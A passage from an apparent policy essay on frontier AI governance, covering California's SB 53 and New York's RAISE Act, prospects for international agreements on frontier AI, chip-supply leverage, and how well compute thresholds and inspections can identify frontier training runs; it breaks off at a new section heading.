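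The number was one part of both Biden's order and the AI Act, which covered much more. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers, and the Act has rules for hiring software and medical devices. American states narrowed the scope further by passing laws that cover only frontier AI.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, shows that this count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic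 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The California Legislature wanted to watch the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Supporters pointed out in a legislative bill analysis that the companies above the compute threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But the heavier duties depend on revenue, which measures what a company can afford, so a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model while owing only the lighter duties. The legislature concedes in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

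New York's RAISE Act originally applied a different test, covering models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's definition of a frontier model. It also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The preamble in the New York State Senate text repeats California's sentence about developers "taking due care" almost word for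 word. Academic research is exempt, according to MultiState.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. By mid-November 2026, New York had opened registration for large developers and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states.

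| Text | What it covers | Where it draws the line | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Superintelligence projects | Capability or resources such as compute, with no number | All projects below the line |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Foundation models that could threaten public safety severely | Possible danger, with 10²⁶ FLOP as a suggested floor | Narrow models, even dangerous ones |
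| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Highly capable, general-purpose systems | No number | Tools without significant global risks |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (rescinded 2025) | Dual-use foundation models | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Smaller models, for this reporting duty |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | General-purpose models and some narrow AI | At or above the level of the best current models | Nothing formally; other AI issues go mostly to existing forums |
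| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Other general-purpose models, which have lighter duties |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Foundation models and their developers | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Smaller models |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | As in California | As in California | Smaller models and academic research |

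### Who wanted the narrower object?

Companies that expected to be regulated helped draw the line between frontier AI and other AI. OpenAI's founders wrote their post themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer. The paper states that its listed authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim. Five of Ho's group of 11 had ties to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and Ho (2023) announced the group's paper on Google DeepMind's website in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*. Five people worked on both papers, but the two groups also included university researchers with no such ties. Peter Cihon, lead author of the 2020 paper on centralization, gave feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

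Critics said the developers had something to gain. Howard, as summarized in the Institute for Law & AI review, objected to central control over who may develop and use frontier models. He thought it would favour laboratories that were already powerful and criminals willing to steal models, and would make societies less free. For example, if training a frontier model requires a licence, the companies that already hold one are safer from competition.

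The exemptions suggest self-interest as another possible motive. OpenAI proposed strict international supervision for systems that did not exist and ordinary treatment for "today's systems", which included its own products. A narrow law also spares a developer from rules about bias or privacy in the models it already sells, unless another law covers those issues.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may come to favour it. They wanted governments to be able to act against abuses of market dominance, to support wide access to low-risk systems, and to consult academics and civil society before introducing the proposals. They defended the compute floor as a way to protect small and academic developers, whose models would add very little to overall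 risk. They also said frontier rules should be only one part of AI policy and that the harms of existing systems needed urgent attention.

This is a good answer to the complaint that frontier rules would crush small companies, since most of them would never reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It is less convincing for a new rival trying to catch up with OpenAI or Google, because that company would have to cross the threshold and might then need a licence from a regulator advised by its competitors. The promise of a broader policy also depends on governments passing the other laws. The EU did, but the state frontier laws don't address bias or privacy by themselves.

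The laws that followed only partly support the charge. California's law requires disclosure but no licence to train a model, so it does little to hinder new competitors. The bill's opponents pressed to narrow it further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to their concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers. In New York, the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster notes. Companies had more to gain from weak duties than from a narrow definition, and by 2026 the state laws included both.

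## Does a smaller object make agreement between states easier?

California and New York can regulate frontier developers without any other government's consent, but an international body needs the consent of the states it would bind. Advocates of a body for frontier AI alone expect it to need the consent of far fewer states.

### The argument from fewer parties

Almost every state has companies that build or buy software for hiring or health care, so an agreement on those uses needs almost every state to join. An agreement on frontier AI needs only a few essential parties. It would fail without these states because frontier developers or key chip suppliers are in their territory. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch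 AI's database and found that these two countries accounted for nearly all of it.

The chip suppliers add a few more states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) places these suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies, while each product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An agreement on frontier AI might therefore need about six governments instead of nearly two hundred.

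The other states, which have no frontier developer, would give up little by joining. They would keep their own laws on privacy, policing and hospitals, and would lose a freedom they weren't using. Even rules on hardware would not affect most of their computing, since Belfield and co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

States also disagree less about catastrophe than about most other effects of AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that the EU, the United States and China take different approaches to privacy, and see no need for these approaches to converge. They focused on frontier AI because they thought all states shared an interest in preventing threats to public safety. The permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, all want to avoid a global disaster, and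 none of them wants small groups to gain the means to cause one.

If all this is right, the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules loosens. Climate negotiators softened their rules to bring in the emitters that the Kyoto Protocol had missed. A frontier agreement that bound only the United States and China would reach nearly all frontier training, so it could keep strict rules and still cover most of the problem.

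The START treaties, which cut American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, are an arms control precedent with two main parties and very intrusive rules. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the first treaty let each side inspect suspicious activity at short notice and keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. The Biological Weapons Convention has many more members and no formal inspections, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

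Still, the number of members can't be the whole explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and its organization inspects them. Perhaps so many governments accepted strict rules because few of them still wanted chemical weapons, but many governments want frontier AI.

### Fewer parties, each with a veto

Most states would give up little by joining because the rules would fall on others. The United States and China would bear most of the burden, and they have the most to lose. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that the leading AI states might be the most averse to regulation. Narrowing the object to frontier AI makes each of those states indispensable to an agreement.

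An indispensable state can block an agreement by refusing to join, and can wreck it later by leaving. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Its stated reason, Western support for Ukraine, was unrelated to missile counts. A state can also hold a veto inside an organization. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists.

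Both main AI powers have reasons to use a veto. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. They say China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

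The shared interest in avoiding catastrophe may not be enough to overcome this. Trager and colleagues concede that powerful states' interests diverge somewhat on AI regulation, whereas they largely matched on nuclear power and aviation. The nuclear-armed states agreed that *other* states should not get the bomb, which is much easier than agreeing to limits on themselves. Wilkinson's group describe very advanced AI as a prize that would give the winner an unmatched strategic advantage, so a government that fears the danger could respond by racing to build it first.

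An invented example shows how a shorter list and more reluctant members pull against each other. The percentages come from no study, and the calculation assumes that each state decides independently. If an agreement needs *n* states and each joins with probability *p*, the chance that all of them join is

$$P(\text{all join}) = p^n$$

| States needed | Chance that each joins | Chance that all join |
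|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% |

Cutting the list from ten states to two more than doubles the chance of success, even if each remaining state is only 50% likely to join. The two agreements are equally likely to succeed if that figure is about 33%, and at 30% the smaller one is less likely to succeed.

Taking eight other states off the list shouldn't by itself make the United States or China more reluctant to agree. If two of the original ten states had each been 30% likely to agree and the other eight 80% likely, the broad agreement would have succeeded less than 2% of the time, and narrowing it to the two reluctant states would have raised the chance of success about sixfold. Reluctance grows when the content of the agreement changes along with the list. A vague declaration on all AI barely constrains a great power, while a strict rule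 on its largest training runs constrains it heavily. Advocates want the narrower object largely so that they can have the stricter rule, so they risk making the remaining states less willing to agree, which could cancel the advantage of needing fewer of them.

Assuming that states decide independently probably also makes narrowing look better than it is, because real governments watch each other. If all ten states always made the same choice, they would all join 80% of the time, while two states that did so at 50% would both join only half the time. Rivals might even make opposite choices, each preferring to stay out once the other has committed, and then they would never both join. Narrowing helps only if it doesn't make the essential parties much more reluctant, which no formula can determine.

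### Certifying countries instead of companies

One way to deal with reluctant states is to put those that stay out at a disadvantage. Trager and colleagues, including two Microsoft employees, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries after checking that they had put its minimum standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so a state with a leading developer wouldn't have to let foreign inspectors near its secrets. A country without the money or expertise for a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

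They suggest standards that require each country to license three things:

- the development and release of frontier models above a compute threshold, for which they give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example, a tenth of the EU's figure;
- companies that train models with more than a certain amount of compute;
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

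Trager's group add an optional rule that a country must adopt the trade bans to be certified. Punishing a state that cheats normally takes political effort, and each state hopes that another will make it. Under this rule, the punishment would already be in every member's law, and a state would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. They admit that a scheme with this rule would be harder to launch, and that if one key market left, a cascade of others could follow.

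The plan also makes joining more acceptable to great powers. It leaves out military AI, where progress is expected to be slow. It could reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, much as the IAEA guarantees 13 of its 35 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology. A small group of states could start without the holdouts, who might then prefer to join and help write the rules.

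In late 2026 the United States would probably fail the test. It had no federal licence for training a frontier model, and the California and New York laws require disclosure rather than a licence. The organization would have to refuse to certify the country with the most important developers, and its members would have to stop importing American AI. Very few would do so, because developing countries mostly want access to AI infrastructure, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, and richer ones are anxious about losing access to frontier technology. The organization could lower its standards until the United States passed, but it would then have broad membership and weak rules, like Paris.

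China would have a different complaint. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the threat of an export ban has lost some of its force. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, so China could meet every standard and still not get them. The trade penalties would work best on small and middle-sized states that sell AI products abroad, and few of those are essential parties.

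### Chips in exchange for compliance

Belfield's proposal relies more on restricting chip sales. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI, monitor companies and data centres, and share the technology's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which stops its members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could start buying once it complied.

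Suppliers can keep asking developers for compliance because chips go out of date within a few years. A developer can't stay at the frontier with stockpiled chips, so it has to keep buying new ones. Suppliers would start with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, then add audits and on-chip security features, such as a way to verify the chip's location. They would withhold chips from non-members only as a last step.

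The agreement needs only the five supplier countries, which are the United States and four of its allies. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls and Western fears of spying. China could not veto the agreement, since its signature isn't needed. But the agreement can work only if China cannot build frontier models without the members' chips and the United States is willing to maintain the chip controls for years. Belfield assumed both, writing that an independent Chinese supply was "years if not decades away" and that support in both American parties would keep the controls in place for the foreseeable future.

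Chinese chip production has mostly supported the assumption about supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market. They thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In *China's memory giants have a record year*, Downing (2026) reported that no Chinese company was making this memory in volume by late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping some without naming the source.

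China's own market is more mixed. Nvidia had 34% of the market for AI chips in data centres in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Chinese designers together had passed half of the home market. Nvidia still led in frontier training, so foreign chips mattered most for the activity that the agreement would control.

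China has stayed close to the AI frontier despite a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Yet *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) put American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage by renting computing power in other countries. An agreement without China would therefore not bind the second most important frontier country, which is less than a year behind the United States.

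American policy is a bigger problem for the plan. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip that export controls had blocked (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On November 16, 2026, days before Trump was due to meet President Xi, the administration tightened the controls again.

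A new US rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must also obtain a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions. The new rule formally rescinds a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports that the Commerce Department had declined to enforce since early 2025. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

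These controls restrict access to chips, as Belfield had in mind, but for a different purpose. The United States picked the five countries because it thought chips might leak from them to China, not because of how they regulate AI developers, so Malaysia couldn't get off the list by passing a good frontier AI law. Trump said that one side of his administration wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. If access to chips depends on which side is winning, other governments have little reason to believe that compliance will be rewarded.

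Beijing doesn't seem desperate for the reward either. The United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but Forkast reported that the deals stalled while the companies waited for their own government's permission. China wants its AI companies to compete, and it wants customers for its chipmakers too. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. The Global Times has an interest in saying so, but the stalled H200 deals are consistent with that view.

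Other countries may eventually have a second supplier. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so it couldn't equip many countries soon. The current suppliers' leverage probably stays strong until around 2030, when Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to have eased. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, so the suppliers could lose much of their leverage before those institutions can use it.

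### Can states agree before something goes wrong?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks the main governments don't want any agreement, and argues that no large AI power has an incentive to advance a proposal the others could accept. If so, a better design won't help, though advocates treat international governance as a coordination problem with a solution that would suit everyone.

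The United States can regulate American developers by itself, has no AI rules it wants other countries to copy, and would rather win concessions on manufacturing or military bases. Any scheme led by China would make Washington suspicious of whoever joined it. Middle powers can't lead an agreement instead because they have no leverage and know less about AI than the governments they would like to constrain. If they tried, the countries ahead in AI might see the attempt as a ploy to catch up.

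Leicht also thinks diplomacy is too slow. Governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and how much it matters, and each change reopens what they have agreed. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer-market law and almost failed when national leaders noticed AI halfway through. Many governments still hadn't noticed it later. The Biden-era chip rule sorted countries into tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to chips. Leicht was struck by how little countries such as India bargained over their places.

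Leicht expects narrow agreements that react to events. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered one danger from one country, and China and Russia backed it, though the United States left three years later. Leicht therefore accepts a small object and would narrow it further, for example to one kind of cyberattack or the spread of one dangerous capability.

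American self-sufficiency is the weakest part of this case. Congress can control a model trained in California, but not one trained in China or a stolen copy run in a third country. Trager and colleagues give the example of a pathogen designed with AI and released far from where its designers live. The closer Chinese developers come to the frontier, the more the United States needs China's cooperation. Leicht also expects Washington to keep making bilateral deals, and if only two states are essential, a bilateral deal might cover most of the problem. The two governments were at least discussing AI by late 2026. But like START, a deal between them could be strict without creating a central body.

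Finke partly addresses the problem of changing minds by making the agreement easier to leave. A government that isn't sure what it will think of AI in two years may sign one it can withdraw from. Finke imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to cap training compute for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly how long it took to build at least one frontier data centre.

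An easy exit addresses states' fear of being trapped in an agreement, but not the lack of interest that worries Leicht. Finke assumes that the signatories already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. An easy exit also has a drawback, as the other parties to the Paris Agreement found when the United States withdrew.

Wilkinson and colleagues largely share Leicht's diagnosis and think it may take a disaster to change governments' minds. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, states adopted binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators. After each disaster, the same number of states had to agree, but they were much more willing. In the invented example, a crisis addresses the veto problem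 by raising *p* without changing *n*.

The Chatham House group don't want a crisis, and they warn that past ones "have not reliably produced good governance". Opportunities to act pass quickly, and the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, and giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency. Drafting could start soon because Chatham House would leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states bring the treaty into force. That makes the preparation easier but less useful, because the United States and China disagree most on those questions, and their leaders would have to settle them during an emergency.

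A crisis would also affect which AI systems governments focus on. The scenarios in the paper include financial markets frozen by failing AI systems, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, and a loss of control over an AI. If trading software crashed the markets, governments would probably turn to financial regulators and might hardly discuss frontier developers. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor strategy for the worst risks that people attribute to frontier AI, because it depends on the disaster being bad enough to move two great powers but small enough to recover from.

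People who would build institutions now and people who expect to wait for a crisis disagree less about what to do next. Wilkinson and colleagues found that responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. Belfield's early steps would provide some of these. National safety institutes can test models together and compare methods without a treaty. A basic chip registry could start with reports from six companies, five American and one Taiwanese.

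## Can an outside body tell which systems are at the frontier?

A chip registry helps an international body only if the body can use the list of chips to identify models. Advocates of a frontier body think it can, because training a large model takes far more equipment in one place than using it does.

### Why training looked easier to watch than use

An overseer could find a large training run more easily than the dangerous uses of a popular model. The run needs thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers, in buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. To find the dangerous uses, the overseer would have to look inside all the offices, hospitals and private homes where millions of people use the model. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell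 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Inspectors would therefore do most of their work in these two countries, which are also the most able to refuse them.

Regulators can also count compute before a model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, recommends compute thresholds partly because they are objective. Two engineers who count the operations in the same training run should get roughly the same number, even if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

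### What 10²⁶ FLOP takes

The threshold in the California and New York laws is 10²⁶ operations. To turn this into something an inspector can look for, divide it by the useful speed of one chip:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{s \times u \times 3600}$$

Here *C* is training compute, *s* is the chip's rated speed in operations per second, and *u* is the share of that speed the developer gets in practice. Nvidia rates its H100, a chip from 2022, at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training, and the B200, from the next generation, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the example sets *u* at 40 percent. This is slightly generous, since Meta's reported figures for training Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million H100-hours, imply about 35 percent.

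| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful speed at 40% utilization | 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | 9 × 10¹⁴ per second |
| Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 31 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 14,300 |
| Assumed rent per chip-hour | $2 | $4 |
| Cost of compute | about $140 million | about $120 million |

The rents are round numbers for illustration, and real contracts vary a lot. Buying the hardware costs more. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the 32,000 older chips would cost almost $1 billion at $30,000 apiece.

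No small company or hobbyist could do a $140 million run unnoticed, but runs of that size have become routine for a leading developer. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The run would have used about four months of the company's spending in 2023, but would use only a little more than a day's in late 2026. Inspectors can still find the organizations capable of such a run, but the run no longer stands out from the rest of their spending.

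### What an inspector would check

An inspector would probably begin with a cluster's capacity, which is measured in FLOPS, or FLOP per second. This unit is easily confused with FLOP, a total number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that regulatory proposals use both, for example 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. A cluster at that limit would have about 100,000 H100s, and at 40 percent utilization it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days.

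A site's computing capacity limits how large a training run it could have completed, whether or not the developer is honest. Suppose a site has 5,000 H100s. Running at full rated speed for the past 90 days, they could have performed at most 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 7.8 × 10²⁵ with 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the speed. The site can't have completed a 10²⁶-operation run by itself in that time, so the inspector can rule it out unless the developer combined several sites or trained for longer.

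For bigger sites, the inspector needs records. One useful test is to compare two estimates of the compute used in the same run. If a developer declares a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb from earlier gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the site logged 69 million H100-hours of training, the total should be nearer 10²⁶. The gap could have an innocent cause, such as failed runs, small experiments or poor utilization, or the developer could have trained a second model. The inspector would have to ask, and would need enough engineering knowledge to judge the answer.

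Identifying frontier systems from the outside depends on access that outsiders have rarely had. In 2024, most well-known commercial developers did not disclose their training compute, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) had to rely on third-party estimates, such as 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that some companies may not even track the exact figure. The same chips can train models or answer customers' questions, so a busy data centre and a large electricity bill don't prove that a company is training a model.

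Missing chips are harder to deal with than incomplete records. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* for October on trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, three times as many as the example run needs. The data don't show that anyone used them for a secret training run, but a registry missing that many chips couldn't rule one out. An agreement that ignores deliberate evasion may create what *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls "a false sense of security" and delay work on stronger measures.

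An inspectorate with good access could therefore verify large declared training runs fairly well, but it would be less sure that there were no undeclared ones. It would still need to know whether the declared runs produced the models it should worry about.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker's essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* appeared in July 2024, when the American executive order was still in force and the EU had recently adopted its own compute threshold. Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued that compute thresholds, as governments had designed them, were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds assumed people could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

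Small recent models were already beating much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, outperformed 2023's Falcon 180B on common tests. By the same rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, so Llama used roughly a fifth of the compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

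In the OECD's public consultation on thresholds that year, seven of the 45 participants recommended her essay, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Only three participants thought compute thresholds were good enough on their own, and four strongly opposed them. Most of those who discussed the subject wanted to combine compute with something else.

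Hooker's argument is strongest against using compute to measure danger. It is weaker against using compute to choose which models to examine, since most of the smaller models that outperformed their predecessors were still far behind the best models of their time. Her argument has grown stronger since 2024, though how much stronger depends on how fast developers learn to achieve the same performance with less compute.

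### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the compute they need to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. If it falls threefold a year, developers could match a model trained at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, which is just above the European threshold.

A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that imply a halving every six to eight months, including one that *The Price of Progress* (2025) derived from the prices of running open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the real figure is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate comes from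 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to what an inspector has to find:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP for a 10²⁶ model's ability after two years | H100s to train it in 90 days |
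|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

If the compute needed to train a system with the same abilities falls threefold, an inspector is still looking for a substantial data centre, but if it falls sixtyfold, the hardware fits in a cupboard. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that under an agreement limiting training, regulators must lower the threshold to keep covering systems with the same abilities, and eventually people can train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Governing AI through compute would stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

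The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. For each level of ability, MIRI's researcher found the models that reached it with the least compute and drew a line through them over time. Such lines often rest on a few points, and Epoch AI notes that the same approach has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The more elaborate statistical methods also have problems. Epoch AI's author concedes that a false assumption in one of his earlier papers may have inflated the rate up to ninefold.

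Small operators may also gain less than these averages suggest. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design called the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If other improvements follow this pattern, the biggest developers benefit most, and the industry's average rate would overstate the gains for somebody with 300 chips. But the runs were tiny, and nobody has repeated the comparison at close to frontier scale.

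Inventing a better algorithm also takes compute, because researchers have to test it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that restricting compute may therefore slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the restrictions. This slowdown would help a treaty that caps training everywhere more than a body that only inspects, because the companies of that body's members would keep experimenting and their methods would spread.

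How much the erosion matters depends on what the body is for. If its job is to watch the most capable models, it can ignore a two-year-old ability once everyone has it, since the leading developers will have moved on to larger training runs. But if its job is to keep a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, out of the wrong hands, that ability is no less dangerous two years later. Proposals for a frontier body usually promise to control dangerous abilities but instead measure which models are most capable.

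### Compute at the time of use

A training threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, known as inference compute. Reasoning models can work on a problem for minutes or hours, writing out intermediate steps and checking them, and they often do better with more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the rules that use compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

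Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect on governance depends on where developers spend the extra inference compute. If they spend most of it when customers use the model, training compute becomes a poor guide to what the model can do, and rules based on it stop working. If they spend it inside the company, for instance by having a model produce long solutions and training the next model on them, the effects are less clear. This kind of inference is part of development, so a regulator could count it as training, and an inspector could see the chips used for it.

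OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, soon became an example of the second kind. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, because OpenAI put its effort into further training of a smaller model. So a company's newest flagship doesn't always come from its largest training run, although GPT-6 would probably return to larger runs, according to an analysis of the case listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

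Inference has meanwhile become a large part of the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report of about four units of compute for inference to every one for training, and expects the balance to tip further. It suggests that regulators estimate ability from both, roughly like this:

$$S = a \log C_{\text{train}} + b \log C_{\text{use}}$$

The weights *a* and *b* measure how much each kind of compute contributes. If they were equal, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match one trained with 10²⁶ whenever its user gave it ten times as much compute for the task. In practice the weights would differ between tasks, and someone would have to estimate them.

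A regulator can determine a model's *C*<sub>train</sub> before release, but *C*<sub>use</sub> depends on the customer and varies from day to day. A frontier body that counted both would have to find out who was using the model and how much compute they were using. The main attraction of narrowing the object to frontier AI was that nobody needed this information.

Ord saw one benefit for regulators if the most impressive abilities need a great deal of inference. A criminal who stole or downloaded a model would need a lot of chips to get the best out of it, so monitoring large data centres would remain useful. But that protection is weakening. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Supply is growing too. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as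 fast as raw computing power.

### Copying a model's abilities
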